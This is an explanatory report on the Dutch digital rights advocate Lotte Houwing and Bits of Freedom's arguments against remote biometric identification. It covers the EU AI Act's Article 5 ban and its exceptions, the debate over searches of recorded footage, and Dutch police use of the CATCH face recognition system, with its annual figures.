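# Lotte Houwing on the EU AI Act ban on remote biometric identification

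## Who is Lotte Houwing, and what was the case against face recognition in public space?

Lotte Houwing is a policy advisor at Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, and works on state surveillance. From 2020 on, she and her organisation argued that face recognition and similar techniques should not be used in streets, stations and other spaces open to the public. The European Union addressed the same question in its AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and which became final in 2024. Article 5 of the Act, which lists prohibited practices, forbids police to identify people in public by their bodily traits in real time. It allows exceptions for certain purposes, and Bits of Freedom wanted a much broader ban.

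Houwing has a background in philosophy and law. According to her biography on about:intel, a website on surveillance, she leads Bits of Freedom's work on government surveillance and won a complaint against the Dutch intelligence agencies over bulk datasets they held unlawfully. Bits of Freedom is an Amsterdam foundation that dates from 1999 and accepts no money from governments or Big Tech, according to its *About us* page. In November 2020 it and other members of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of such organisations, launched a coalition of 12 groups called Reclaim Your Face. The coalition wanted to outlaw "biometric mass surveillance", its term for the untargeted use of biometric systems on people in public space, according to EDRi's *Campaign “Reclaim Your Face” calls for a Ban on Biometric Mass Surveillance* (2020).

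Houwing is the sole author of *Stop the Creep of Biometric Surveillance Technology* (2020), an opinion in the European Data Protection Law Review. She and Maaike Zeeuw of Amnesty International signed *Input Bits of Freedom & Amnesty International voor het CD Politie* (2023), a letter to members of the Dutch parliament. She also signed, on the organisation's behalf, the letter about police face recognition that Bits of Freedom (2024) sent to the Dutch data protection authority. The Bits of Freedom website has an author archive for "lotte" with further posts, including two from January 2020 and one on the AI Act from February 2022. These are very probably hers too, because the staff page lists only one Lotte, although they are written in the organisation's "we". The organisation's topic pages, annual report and letters without a personal signature can be attributed only to Bits of Freedom.

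### How remote biometric identification works

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, usually without their involvement, by comparing their face or another bodily trait with a database. In face recognition, software finds a face in a camera image and converts it into a template, a set of numbers that represents its features. The software then compares this template with those in a database, which may be a short watchlist or a national identity register, and reports a match if two templates are similar enough. Two images of the same person never give quite the same numbers, so the system needs a threshold for how similar the templates must be. A looser threshold finds more of the people being sought but also wrongly flags more people who aren't.

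EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* (2023), a guide for lawmakers, distinguishes identification from verification. Verification compares a face with one stored template to confirm that people are who they say they are, as a phone does when its owner looks at it, while identification compares a face with many templates to find out who somebody is. No particular distance makes a system remote, so EDRi asks whether it can scan people who have not presented themselves to it and who may not know about it. A traveller who enrols at home and then steps up to an airport kiosk that scans nobody else is identified, but not remotely. Ceiling cameras in the same airport that flag everyone who has not enrolled are remote, since they have to scan the whole hall. Airports, shops and stadiums all count as publicly accessible, even where people have to pay to get in.

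The AI Act also distinguishes systems by when they compare data. Under *Recital 17*, one of the Act's introductory explanatory paragraphs, real-time systems capture data, compare it and identify people instantly or without a significant delay. Operators cannot avoid the rules by adding a short delay. Retrospective identification, which the Act calls "post", uses existing images, such as footage from a security camera or a private device, and compares them only after a significant delay. The recital does not define "significant" in minutes or hours.

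### How the EU makes a law

An EU law of this kind begins with a proposal from the Commission, the EU's executive. The European AI Fund's *The EU AI Regulation* explains that the European Parliament and the member states must then adopt it. The member states act through the Council, which is made up of national ministers. Parliament and the Council each decide on their changes to the text. Their negotiators then meet the Commission in closed sessions called trilogues to agree on a single version, which both institutions must approve. For the AI Act, Kalpakos (2023), in *Defining the Future*, puts the final trilogue session on 6 December 2023. A provisional agreement followed, then approval by the member states' ambassadors and two parliamentary committees, and Parliament's vote on 13 March 2024. So even if campaigners won a majority in Parliament for a broad ban, negotiators could still narrow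 it in trilogues that the campaigners could not attend.

### Four objections

Houwing's opinion appeared in mid-2020, almost a year before the Commission's proposal. The opinion covers only the surveillance of public space, not phone unlocking. Its main example is face recognition, but Houwing extended the argument to every biometric technique that can serve the same purpose.

She first argued that people cannot opt out. They have to enter public space, however it is legally defined, to take part in society, and they cannot change their faces or leave them behind. Some countries also forbid people to cover their faces. Cameras can capture faces covertly and from a distance. Bits of Freedom had shown how little equipment this takes by combining Amazon's freely accessible Rekognition software with a public livestream. EDRi described the result as a perfect stalker tool. Data protection law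 often relies on consent, and EDRi argued that people who need to enter a space cannot freely consent to being scanned there.

Houwing's next objection was that searching for a few people means scanning everyone. To keep people on a watchlist out of a building, a system has to analyse every visitor, because only the comparison shows who is not on the list. Engineers usually call identification "one-to-many" matching. EDRi later suggested that "many-to-many" describes remote identification better, since every passer-by is included in the comparison even when the police are looking for one person.

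Houwing added that the databases tend to grow. She cited a 2016 study that found half of all adults in the United States were in a police face recognition database, and a figure of 1.4 million people, or one in 12 citizens, for the Dutch criminal database. Both figures count people whose faces are stored, and neither is evidence that anyone scans crowds against the databases. Houwing did not discuss systems that delete the templates of non-matching passers-by within seconds. Deletion would probably not have satisfied her, because she wanted to protect people's ability to move about without anyone checking who they are. Readers who think the harm starts with storage, or with a wrong match, will find this objection less compelling than she did.

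In the opinion, Houwing also called face surveillance "discriminatory by design", partly because the technology is less accurate on women, transgender and non-binary people and people of colour, who are therefore more likely to be misidentified. She also argued that police use these systems to sort people and treat them differently, and that in an unequal society the sorting will most likely deepen the inequality even if the error rates even out. Her opinion does not explain how. The 2023 letter from Bits of Freedom and Amnesty International comes closer, citing a warning from American researchers that police lists in the United States contain considerably more Black faces than white ones. A system that recognised everybody equally well would still pick out more Black passers-by, because more of them would be on the list. "By design" is a strong phrase for this, since the effect depends on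 who is in the database and where the police put the cameras. *Facial recognition* (2020), a Bits of Freedom conference talk from that January, focused on the cameras, asking whether people would still feel safe near a gay bar, a mosque or a synagogue with face surveillance at the door.

Houwing's last objection is philosophical. She wrote that a technology brings its assumptions with it, and that biometrics reduces people to "walking barcodes" by turning their bodies into measurements. She considered software that claims to read emotions or personality from a face even worse, and compared it to physiognomy, the discredited idea that facial features reveal character. No experiment could settle this objection, and it is the one least likely to persuade a police chief, but it explains why she did not think engineers could fix the other problems.

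### Why better accuracy might make things worse

In 2020 much of the public criticism of face recognition was about its mistakes. Houwing thought it was risky to rely on this argument, because developers might reduce the mistakes to a level that politicians would accept, and the argument would then fail. She suggested that face recognition, at least as a tool of mass surveillance, may become "more dangerous, the better it works".

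The opinion gives this thought only a few lines, but an example with invented numbers makes it clearer. If 100,000 travellers pass through a station each day and the system wrongly flags one in every 1,000, it produces about 100 false alarms a day, which burden the people stopped and are a nuisance to the police. A hundredfold improvement would cut that to about one a day, sparing the other 99 people. But the cameras would still scan all 100,000 travellers, and an operator who replaced the watchlist with a national identity register would have a reliable record of who passed through and when. The older system's record would have been full of errors. Greater accuracy therefore reduces the harm from mistaken identification but increases the harm from being correctly identified.

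Whether the second harm outweighs the first depends on whether the operator ever makes that swap. If the list stayed short and the police deleted everything else, a more accurate system would look like a clear improvement to anyone who did not object to the scan itself. The argument therefore depends largely on Houwing's prediction that these limits would not hold.

### A moratorium, new rules or a ban

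That prediction shaped her view of the proposed remedies, including a moratorium, which would suspend the technology until governments had dealt with the most pressing concerns. Houwing worried that in the meantime companies would lobby and look for markets, the public would get used to the technology, and campaigners would have to mobilise the same citizens repeatedly until they gave up. She also worried that calling for a moratorium pending a legal framework might suggest that the existing law was unclear. Bits of Freedom's *We need to be bolder* (2020), a January post in the "lotte" archive, had already made most of these points, some in the same words.

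Houwing also worried about new regulation, because rules that set out when police may use face surveillance give them a legal basis for using it, and that basis can be expanded. She called this function creep, the gradual spread of a measure beyond its first purpose, and described two ways it can happen. The first is that the permitted uses expand, either because lawmakers add purposes or because the authorities interpret the existing categories more broadly. The scope of a power limited to terrorism, for example, depends on whom the government considers a terrorist, and she pointed to non-violent groups on a British counter-terrorism list. The second is that access to the data expands, since government bodies like to combine their databases in the name of fighting fraud. Her example was SyRI, a Dutch system that linked personal data from different agencies.

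Neither example involves face recognition, so they support the prediction only by analogy. The analogy seems fair, because in both cases the expansion came from how governments classify people and share files, and a face database would be subject to the same practices. Once the AI Act existed, Rosamunde Van Brakel made a related argument in *Will facial recognition cameras soon be everywhere in public spaces*. She warned that national laws based on the Act's exceptions would allow the infrastructure to be installed widely, even if police switched it on only under specific conditions.

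Houwing was more hesitant about a ban in the opinion than the later campaign would suggest. She noted that several American cities had banned face recognition, but thought Europe already had better tools. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the processing of biometric data in principle, with exceptions. The Law Enforcement Directive, its counterpart for the police, permits it only where strictly necessary, with safeguards and a basis in law. She doubted that any legal basis could meet those conditions while allowing the mass processing that face surveillance requires. She therefore preferred strong enforcement of the existing rules, which would also strengthen them for other purposes. But she conceded that enforcement might be "the weakest link in the chain" and that people would be unprotected during years of litigation, so an explicit ban "might be needed" as well.

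The January post had said that European law left no room for face surveillance in public space, "Period". The opinion is more cautious, saying that mass processing "seems to be at odds" with that law. The cautious wording was safer, since even EDRi wrote three years later that the Law Enforcement Directive contains no clear prohibition on processing biometric data. Enforcing existing law is therefore weakest against the police, the users who worried Houwing most.

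Bits of Freedom at first took differing positions on whether a new law was needed. On its undated topic page, *Biometric surveillance*, it says that current privacy law already prohibits the practice and that there is no need for regulation or a moratorium. In the section of its 2020 annual report titled *We launched a European campaign against biometric surveillance*, it called for a legislative ban. *Beter beschermd tegen biometrie* (2021), an article from the Rathenau Institute, a Dutch organisation that studies technology and society, proposed a statutory ban on biometric identification in public space, with permits for cases where verification is appropriate.

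Houwing's position hardened. In the 2023 letter, Bits of Freedom and Amnesty International argued that parliament could not create a valid legal basis for identifying people en masse without individual suspicion, because such surveillance is disproportionate by definition. They set aside searches for an individual suspect. Enforcement also remained a problem. In March 2024 Houwing told the data protection authority that the police had approved at least one new use of face recognition, beyond their existing face-comparison system CATCH. Documents obtained by Bits of Freedom indicated that the police had neither made a data protection impact assessment nor asked their own data protection officer for advice. In July 2026 Bits of Freedom and Amnesty International were still asking for more enforcement in their *Welkomstbrief aan de nieuwe voorzitter van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2026),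 a letter to the authority's new chair, arguing that organisations knew their legal duties and refused to change.

An explicit ban has a difficulty that the opinion does not discuss. A ban is also new law, and any exceptions lawmakers attach to it can become the limited legal basis that Houwing feared from regulation. The Commission's 2021 proposal was a ban with such exceptions.

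## What did the Commission propose in 2021, and why did Bits of Freedom object to the exceptions?

The Commission published its draft of the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Article 5 prohibited four practices. The bans on harmful manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups and social scoring by public authorities had no exceptions. The fourth ban, in Article 5(1)(d), covered real-time remote biometric identification by the police and had three exceptions.

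### What the ban covered

The Commission official Kilian Gross listed five conditions that all had to be met for the police prohibition to apply in *AI Act proposal* (2021), a slide presentation for negotiators from the member states. The use had to serve law enforcement, which excluded national security. The system had to identify a person from among many, not just verify an identity. It had to work remotely and in real time, and the police had to use it in a physical place open to the public.

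Gross explained that the ban applied, for example, if the police checked every face in a town square live against their own database. It did not apply if they analysed footage of a past event, such as the 2017 G20 summit in Hamburg, or to the Danish football club Brøndby IF, which scanned faces outside its stadium to spot banned fans. The draft classed both these uses as high-risk, so they were allowed if the systems met the Act's technical requirements and the users complied with data protection law. The ban covered only the use of real-time systems, so companies could still develop and sell them.

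Gross described the Commission's Article 5 prohibitions as "deliberately narrow", so that they would stay proportionate and not hinder innovation. According to the draft's recitals, the Commission singled out live use by the police because it can make people feel constantly watched and deter them from demonstrating, and because it leaves little time to check or correct a match before officers act on it.

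### The three exceptions

The police could still use real-time identification where this was "strictly necessary" for one of three objectives. *Facial Recognition-Related Provisions in the Draft AI Regulation* (2021), a collection of extracts for a workshop, reproduces the wording. In short, the objectives were:

- looking for "specific potential victims of crime", such as missing children;
- averting a terrorist attack, or another "specific, substantial and imminent threat" to someone's life or physical safety;
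- finding, identifying or prosecuting people who had committed an offence on a set list, or whom the police suspected of one.

For the first exception, Gross gave the example of a kidnapped child. For the second, he imagined credible signs of an attack on a football match, where the police would switch on the system at strategic places some hours before kick-off. For the third, he described a wanted murderer reportedly on the train from Madrid to Barcelona, whom the police could look for at the station for a limited time.

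The third exception covered much more than cases like a murderer on a train. It used the list of 32 offence categories from the law on the European Arrest Warrant, which includes murder, rape and terrorism but also fraud, swindling, product piracy and trafficking in stolen vehicles. The offence also had to carry a maximum sentence of at least three years in the country concerned. A fairly minor fraud could meet that threshold if the same statute also covered serious ones, because the test was the longest sentence the law allows, not the sentence a suspect is likely to receive. The Commission acknowledged in a recital that face recognition would be necessary and proportionate "to highly varying degrees" across the list.

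A judge or an independent administrative authority had to authorise each use in advance. The police had to submit a reasoned request, which could be granted only on objective evidence or clear indications that the use was necessary and proportionate. This meant weighing the harm likely to occur without the system against its consequences for the rights of "all persons concerned". The police also had to observe limits on time, place and the people sought.

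In a "duly justified situation of urgency", the police could start using the system without authorisation and request it during or after the use. A recital limited this to cases where getting authorisation beforehand was objectively impossible, and said the police should apply as soon as they could. But the article set no deadline in hours, and it did not require the police to stop or to delete the results if the judge refused.

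None of the exceptions applied automatically. A member state that wanted its police to use them had to pass a national law with detailed rules, and it could adopt only some of them or none. This partly addresses the worry in Houwing's 2020 opinion that limited rules would give the police a legal basis, since police in a country without such a law could not have used the exceptions. But a government that wanted to legislate would have had a list of purposes that the EU had already accepted.

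### What Bits of Freedom asked for

On 5 August 2021 Bits of Freedom sent the Commission a three-page position paper on the draft. The named contact is Nadia Benaissa, and Houwing's name does not appear. Bits of Freedom (2021) asked the Commission to prohibit the practices in Article 5 without exceptions. It agreed that biometric surveillance should be banned in public space, but thought the Commission had defined the ban too narrowly and the exceptions too broadly.

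Four of its objections concerned the scope of the ban. The first was that the ban covered only identification. It left out other systems that automatically recognise human features, as well as "singling out", which means picking one person out of a crowd without necessarily learning who they are. For example, a camera network could single out a man by tracking his gait from platform to platform, without matching him to a database.

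Bits of Freedom also objected that the ban covered only real-time systems and only law enforcement. The police could run the same search on recorded images without following the authorisation rules for live use, and people remained exposed to the same technology when others used it. Amnesty International, too, criticised the gaps for recorded images and private users in its reaction to the proposal.

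The last of the four objections was that the draft excluded online spaces. Bits of Freedom feared that companies would keep scraping photographs from social media to build commercial face databases. Changing the definition of public space would not have stopped them, because Article 5(1)(d) restricted how the police identify people, not how companies collect pictures. In the paper, Bits of Freedom therefore asked for the prohibition to cover the scraped data as well.

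The gap for private users was smaller than it looks from Article 5 alone, because the GDPR's general prohibition already bound companies. The problem with shops and stadiums was mainly enforcement. National law could authorise the police under the Law Enforcement Directive, so the AI Act would have changed what the law allowed them to do.

Bits of Freedom also wrote that terms in the exceptions, such as "potential" victim and "preventive" use, gave too little guidance on the limits. The criticism of "potential" has some force. When a child goes missing, the police often can't know whether a crime has taken place, so a search for victims has to include potential ones. But "potential victims" could also mean people who might become victims later, and the draft left the meaning unclear. The word "specific" ruled out searches for a whole category of people, though not for a long list of named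 individuals. The criticism of "preventive" is weaker, because the exception did not contain that word. It referred to the prevention of a "specific, substantial and imminent threat", which is much stricter than prevention in general.

The paper's broadest objection was that the gaps and exceptions together would keep the infrastructure for biometric surveillance available, and might even encourage its use. This seems right, particularly for emergencies. The police can't search a station for a kidnapped child within the hour unless they already have suitable cameras, software and trained staff, on site or ready to be brought there. A country would therefore need to keep the equipment permanently, even if it used the exception for only a few hours a year.

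### One missing child and 100,000 faces

Limiting the purpose of a search doesn't limit how many people are scanned. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the police are looking for a missing child who may be among a station's 100,000 visitors that day. If every visitor passes a camera, the system scans all of them, though at least 99,999 have nothing to do with the case. Software that skipped adults would still have to examine each face to estimate its age.

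Now suppose the police are looking for 1,000 fugitives instead. The number of comparisons rises from 100,000 to 100 million, but the system scans the same 100,000 people. If one comparison in 100,000 gives a false match, the search for the child produces about one false alarm and the search for the fugitives about 1,000. So the narrower purpose protects people against being mistaken for someone else, but it does nothing to reduce the scanning. (The draft had a separate safeguard against mistakes, since two people had to confirm a match before anyone acted on it.)

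Limits on time and place reduce the number of people scanned. If the child was last seen near the station at three o'clock and the police run the system for two of the station's 20 opening hours, they scan about 10,000 people, assuming visitors arrive evenly. Using the cameras at only one entrance would lower the number further. The draft required such limits but left their extent to national law and the judge.

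The EU's data protection authorities had made much the same objection in June 2021. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a joint opinion on the draft, *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021). They warned that a system might process the data of an "indiscriminate and disproportionate number" of people, such as passengers in airports and train stations, to identify only a few. They added that nobody had worked out how to inform all those people properly or let them exercise their rights in time.

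The authorities called for a general ban on automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces, "in any context". The ban would have covered private users as well as the police, and gait, voice and keystrokes as well as faces. It went further than Article 5 on almost every point that Bits of Freedom raised seven weeks later. In *Toezichthouders wijzen de weg naar een breder verbod op gezichtsherkenning* (2022), Bits of Freedom welcomed the EDPB's decision to repeat the call in its guidelines.

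The Commission's draft required judges to weigh the consequences for "all persons concerned", which would include the 99,999 other visitors. The authorities therefore went too far when they wrote that the Commission seemed to have overlooked its duties towards everyone under surveillance, as opposed to suspects. But data protection law requires more than weighing these visitors' interests, because it gives each of them rights of their own.

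### The Dutch argument over a total ban

The joint opinion reached the Dutch parliament within days. On 22 June 2021, Van der Lee, Bouchallikh and Piri (2021), in *Motie van het lid Van der Lee c.s*, cited the authorities' call and asked the government to press in Europe for a total ban on biometric recognition in public space. Prime Minister Mark Rutte replied that the subject was not on the agenda of the coming European summit and that he could not judge the motion, but would advise against it if he had to give advice, according to the debate record in Tweede Kamer's *Europese top van 24-25 juni 2021* (2021). Van der Lee agreed to hold the motion over, and it is missing from the next day's votes in Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Europese top van 24 en 25 juni 2021* (2021). The motion therefore shows what three members wanted, but not whether a majority agreed.

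The Dutch government (2021) gave its considered answer in a letter from three ministers on 18 October. It shared the authorities' concerns but rejected their absolute bans. It reasoned that most fundamental rights, including privacy, can be restricted if the restriction has a basis in law, is necessary for its aim and proportionate to the interest at stake, and no less intrusive means are available. On this reasoning, an absolute ban leaves no room to weigh these factors and so rules out lawful uses along with unlawful ones. The ministers saw such bans as exceptional and gave the prohibition of torture as an example. Where a ban was needed, they preferred a specific one on the principle of "no, unless".

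This is a serious argument, but it leaves out a distinction. Lawmakers can refuse to weigh interests at all, as with torture, or they can weigh them once for a whole category of cases and decide that the practice will almost never be justified. The data protection authorities did the second when they wrote that they could not see how the practice would ever meet the requirements of necessity and proportionality. Article 5 of the draft already contained three prohibitions without exceptions, so a categorical ban would not have been unusual. The ministers could have answered with a case in which scanning a crowd would pass their three tests, but they gave none in their letter. In a later letter, the Dutch government told parliament that it had not yet approved any police use of face recognition other than CATCH.

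Asress Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University London, defended the exceptions in more detail in a 2022 article. He accepted that real-time identification could lead to false arrests, discrimination and a more entrenched surveillance culture. But he argued that a categorical ban would lose the benefits of limited use, and that the draft already worked the way fundamental rights law does. It named specific purposes, required the police to prove that a use was justified, and left it to a court or independent authority to decide whether they had.

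Gikay also argued that little would change in practice, because people already tolerate extensive surveillance by technology companies and public places are already full of cameras, with an estimated 5.2 million in Germany alone. These comparisons do little to support his claim and are much weaker than his argument about courts and the burden of proof. A person can object to both kinds of surveillance, as Bits of Freedom does. An ordinary camera records a crowd without checking who is in it, so adding identification changes what the camera does even if nobody installs a new one. The large number of existing cameras may make the change easier, since part of the equipment is already in place.

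### Does the station example defeat the exceptions?

Most people would accept a police officer standing at the station entrance with a photograph of the missing child and looking at everyone who came in. Software does this faster and less visibly, and it can later be used for other purposes, so it needs a stronger justification. The police should have to show that the child is probably there, that officers and announcements would not be enough, and that the system will run briefly and delete everyone else's template. If they can show all this, I find it hard to see why 10,000 brief scans should outweigh a good chance of saving a child's life.

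Bits of Freedom and Amnesty International argued in 2023 that scanning people without individual suspicion is always disproportionate. Anyone who shares that view will disagree, but it is a principle about which intrusions can be justified at all, and it doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

The arithmetic is a bigger problem for the exception for suspects, because there are so many of them. The EDPB and EDPS argued that the number of potential suspects would almost always be "high enough" to justify using the systems continuously. Suppose judges approve 100 three-day searches a year at the same station, each for a different suspect. Every request might look reasonable on its own, but if the searches don't overlap, the system runs for 300 days a year. The draft required judges to set limits for each use, but it didn't require them to count the searches other judges had already approved, and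 it put no cap on the total for any one place.

Nobody could test in 2021 whether judges would have approved that many. A strict judge might have refused most requests about fraud or stolen cars, and a national law could have left those offences out. Tighter rules on time, place and deletion could answer most of the objection to the exception for missing children. The exception for suspects also needed a much shorter list of offences and a limit on how often the police could scan the same place.

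## Why did Bits of Freedom want searches of recorded images banned too?

In a November 2021 letter to the Commission, members of the Dutch Senate's justice committee asked why the ban covered only real-time identification (Eerste Kamer, *Brief van de voorzitter van de vaste commissie voor Justitie en Veiligheid*, 2021). They also asked whether the police could avoid the ban by running face recognition on live images with a ten-second delay.

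In the Commission's reply of 5 February 2022, *Brief van vicevoorzitter Šefčovič van de Europese Commissie en lid Breton*, Šefčovič and Breton (2022) wrote that short delays would still count as real-time, so nobody could use them to get round the ban. They repeated the draft's reasons for singling out live use and added one about existing law. The GDPR's general prohibition already covered identification after the fact by anyone other than the police. Several member states had given the police a legal basis for searching recorded images but had no specific law on live use. A common rule on live use would therefore create a level playing field. Systems for searching recorded images would be classed as high-risk and would need an outside assessment before anyone could sell or use them.

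The level-playing-field argument applies at least as well to searches of recorded images. If some countries had a legal basis for these searches and others did not, the rules on them already differed too.

Bits of Freedom replied later that month in *The European Commission does not sufficiently understand the need for a better AI Act*, a post very probably written by Houwing. The post concedes that common rules have some merit, but argues that police can follow people through public space just as easily with recorded images, and that recordings carry risks of their own. Somebody could tamper with the images before the search. The police could also go through months or years of footage to find out where a person had been and with whom, which would endanger whistle-blowers and journalists' sources.

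In May 2022 the EDPB adopted guidelines on police face recognition that supported part of this. As Bits of Freedom reported, the regulators wrote that retrospective identification is not necessarily less intrusive than real-time identification. That weakens the case for a law in which the delay alone decides whether the ban applies, though it doesn't mean that every search of a recording is as intrusive as a live scan.

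### Where does "real-time" end?

Bits of Freedom made its fullest case for banning these searches in a speech on 8 November 2022, at a meeting in the European Parliament hosted by ten MEPs. The published text, Bits of Freedom's *A limited ban on biometric surveillance undermines its own potential*, is in the first person but doesn't name the speaker. Neither does the programme, Greens/EFA's *Stopping Biometric Mass Surveillance in Europe* (2022), nor the coalition's account, Reclaim Your Face's *Our movement gathered in Brussels*. This report therefore attributes the speech to the organisation rather than to Houwing.

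The speaker called "real-time" a fuzzy term and gave the example of a tennis match broadcast with a 50-second delay. Viewers would call the broadcast live, but technologists might disagree about whether it was. A 50-second delay would probably not have avoided the ban, because the Commission had already said that short delays count as real-time. Longer delays are harder to classify, since the draft set no limit in minutes or hours. If police run the software on a station's footage an hour after it was recorded, they are probably too late to find a traveller on the platform, but they can still learn the same day whom she met there.

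The speaker also warned that a ban limited to live use would encourage the police and other camera operators to store more footage for later analysis. In Biometric Update's *Facial recognition use in public spaces under the microscope in EAB event*, the researcher Jasserand similarly said that retrospective use requires constant recording, because investigators can only look back at events that a camera captured. The speaker gave no example of an operator who had extended storage for this reason, so the warning remains a prediction. Strict limits on how long operators may keep footage would address much of this concern, because no one can search deleted footage.

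The argument about existing cameras is stronger. Live identification requires a connection between the camera and the software, but for a later search the police need only a copy of the recording. According to the speaker, every public and private camera in a city could therefore be used to identify people. Later, in December 2024, the Dutch justice minister, David van Weel, told parliament that images of suspects could come from bodycams, temporary police cameras and municipal cameras. The police can also demand footage from private cameras, and members of the public and companies can hand over their own.

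### Identifying a suspect and tracing a person

The speaker's main example was CATCH, which the Dutch police introduced in 2016. Politie's *Centrale Automatische TeChnologie voor Herkenning (CATCH) Jaarcijfers 2021*, the national police's annual figures, explains how it works. Investigators submit an image of an unknown suspect, such as a still from a shop's security camera. If an expert decides the quality is good enough, the software compares the face with photographs of suspects and convicted people and lists the closest candidates. If the expert finds a candidate who looks like a match, two more experts independently compare the two faces, looking at features such as the ears, eye sockets and wrinkles. The police treat the outcome as a lead.

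This differs from the harms the speaker described, such as finding out how many other demonstrations an arrested protester had attended in the past month, or which other sources a journalist had spoken to. To find these things out, the police would have to start with a known face and look for it in a large amount of footage. Suppose they search 30 days of recordings from 200 cameras, and each camera films 5,000 faces a day. The software would have to examine 30 million faces, many of them the same people on different days, to trace one person. The search includes everyone who walked past, as a live scan does, but it reveals more because it covers a whole month.

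A CATCH search compares one face from the street with faces the police already hold. Bystanders' faces are searched only if investigators submit their images too. Van Weel said that the police used face recognition only afterwards and only to identify suspects of criminal offences, not demonstrators. Law and policy set that limit. The police could technically submit every clear face in a recording of a protest, although the manual checks would make this slow.

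CATCH is therefore an awkward example to use in arguing for a total ban. The Commission had justified limiting the ban to live use partly by saying that live use leaves little time for checks, but with CATCH three experts have time to check. Their checks protect people against mistaken identification but not against harm from a correct one, which was Houwing's larger concern in 2020. The case for a ban is much stronger for tracing people through stored footage than for comparing a robber's face with arrest photographs. A ban on all retrospective identification would have covered both, unless lawmakers had added an exception.

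### What the CATCH figures show

The speaker said that the criminal database held the faces of over 1.5 million people and a separate database of migrants held 6.5 million pictures. The police made about 1,000 searches a year and found a match in about 10% of them. Police figures for the criminal database support this. The database covered 1,579,149 people in December 2021, and experts recognised 104 of the 1,320 images that Dutch investigators submitted that year. In 2020 they had recognised 112 of 1,046.

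That makes roughly 100 matches a year. The speaker complained that the police could not show how much these matches had helped investigations, or whether they could have identified the same people by less intrusive means. The speaker called this a "textbook example of disproportionality". DutchNews.nl (2021) had reported that it was unclear how many of the people recognised in 2020 were convicted.

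The figures don't support such a strong conclusion. Judging whether a measure is proportionate requires weighing its benefits against the intrusion, and here the benefits are unknown. Many people would accept the system if 60 of the 100 matches had identified killers whom nobody could find in any other way, but few would if most had identified shoplifters whom a local officer would have recognised anyway. The police's list of example cases for 2021 includes murder, terrorism, bank card theft and WhatsApp fraud, but gives no numbers for any of them.

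The low match rate proves little either. In 2021 the experts rejected 31% of the images before the software searched for them, and a search that finds nobody may still have been worth trying. The police could have recorded for each match whether detectives had other leads and what became of the case, but they did not. This counts against them because governments have to show that an intrusion on privacy is necessary. Without such a record, the police had not shown that CATCH was proportionate, though that does not establish that it was disproportionate.

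The match rate has risen a great deal since the speech. The table covers only images from Dutch investigations. Its figures for 2020 and 2021 come from the police, those for 2022 and 2023 from Politie's *Centrale Automatische TeChnologie voor Herkenning (CATCH) Jaarcijfers 2023*, and those for 2024 from *Meer gezichten herkend van onbekende verdachten*, an article in the trade publication Security Management based on police information.

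| Year | Images submitted | Usable images | Recognised | Share of all images | Share of usable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,046 | 843 | 112 | 11% | 13% |
| 2021 | 1,320 | 913 | 104 | 8% | 11% |
| 2022 | 1,098 | 631 | 130 | 12% | 21% |
| 2023 | 1,693 | 1,033 | 424 | 25% | 41% |
| 2024 | 2,022 | 884 | 499 | 25% | 56% |

Security Management attributes the improvement to a new algorithm, which the police introduced at the end of 2023. The algorithm can explain only part of it, because the number of matches had already more than tripled during 2023. In 2024 the share of all submitted images that led to a match didn't rise. The experts rejected 56% of the images that year, up from 39%, so the software may have done better partly because it received better pictures.

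The criminal database shrank, at least for a time, to 868,900 people by December 2023, although Houwing had written in 2020 that such databases tend to grow. No reason is included in the police figures. A clean-up may partly explain the drop, since the police had been holding photographs they should have deleted. Security Management's *Duizenden mensen onterecht in gezichtendatabase politie* reported that the responsible service had handled almost 16,200 removal requests in nine years, far fewer than the number of people who qualified. CATCH also became easier to defend after the speech, by a crude measure. It produced one match for every 15,000 people stored in 2021 and one for every 2,000 in 2023.

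But the newer figures still don't show how reliable the matches were. Kathmann, Lahlah and colleagues (2024) asked in *Vragen van de leden Kathmann, Lahlah en Mutluer* how many suspects the police successfully recognised each year, and how many people they arrested or questioned because of a false match. Van Weel replied with the 2023 figures for images and recognitions but gave no number for false matches.

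### Can the police write their own rules?

In February 2023 the justice minister sent parliament a framework that the police had written for their own use of face recognition. Any use other than CATCH must go before a review committee of police staff. If the committee approves, the chief of police must confirm the decision, and the authority responsible for the investigation then decides whether to allow the technology in that particular case.

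Houwing and Maaike Zeeuw of Amnesty International objected in their letter of 12 April 2023. The governing parties had promised not to use face recognition without strict legal limits and oversight, yet the police were judging their own plans by their own rules. Bits of Freedom and Amnesty International argued that the police could assess whether a technology was useful to them, but only parliament and the public could decide whether society wanted it. They asked members of parliament to stop the experiments and to insist on a legal basis and independent oversight before the police went any further. They wanted a ban on mass identification, which they thought no law could justify.

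These two demands are compatible only if a law could justify some uses of face recognition. The letter leaves this open, because it sets aside searches for individual suspects and says only that suspicion would not automatically make the technology acceptable. CATCH searches are searches for individual suspects, so the letter supports a ban on them much less than the speech does.

In March 2024, Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, then justice minister, replied for the government to questions from the member of parliament Sneller (Sneller and Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, *Vragen van het lid Sneller*, 2024). She accepted that no law explicitly provided for police face recognition, but wrote that the Police Act and the Police Data Act gave it a legal basis, because the Police Data Act has rules on biometric data and on automated comparison. She saw no reason for the police to stop using it. In her view, the review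 committee was independent because its members took no part in the investigations and had no interest in the outcome.

She also explained that the police had used a new tool, FaceF1nder, before approving it for general use. The committee had allowed this in one case that might have involved a threat to life. She added that the framework required a data protection impact assessment before any use of face recognition that was likely to pose a high risk to people's rights.

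Eleven days later, Houwing wrote to the data protection authority about the missing assessment and advice. Police units had made six applications for new uses, and the committee had approved at least FaceF1nder. Correspondence that Bits of Freedom obtained through a freedom of information request indicated that nobody had told the data protection officer about the new uses and that the officer had to ask. If that is right, the police either saw no high risk in using face recognition in a possibly life-threatening case or did not follow their own framework. An emergency might excuse a late assessment, but it would hardly excuse not telling the officer. Houwing also pointed out that review by a judge, the ordinary safeguard in criminal procedure, doesn't help in the many cases that never reach court.

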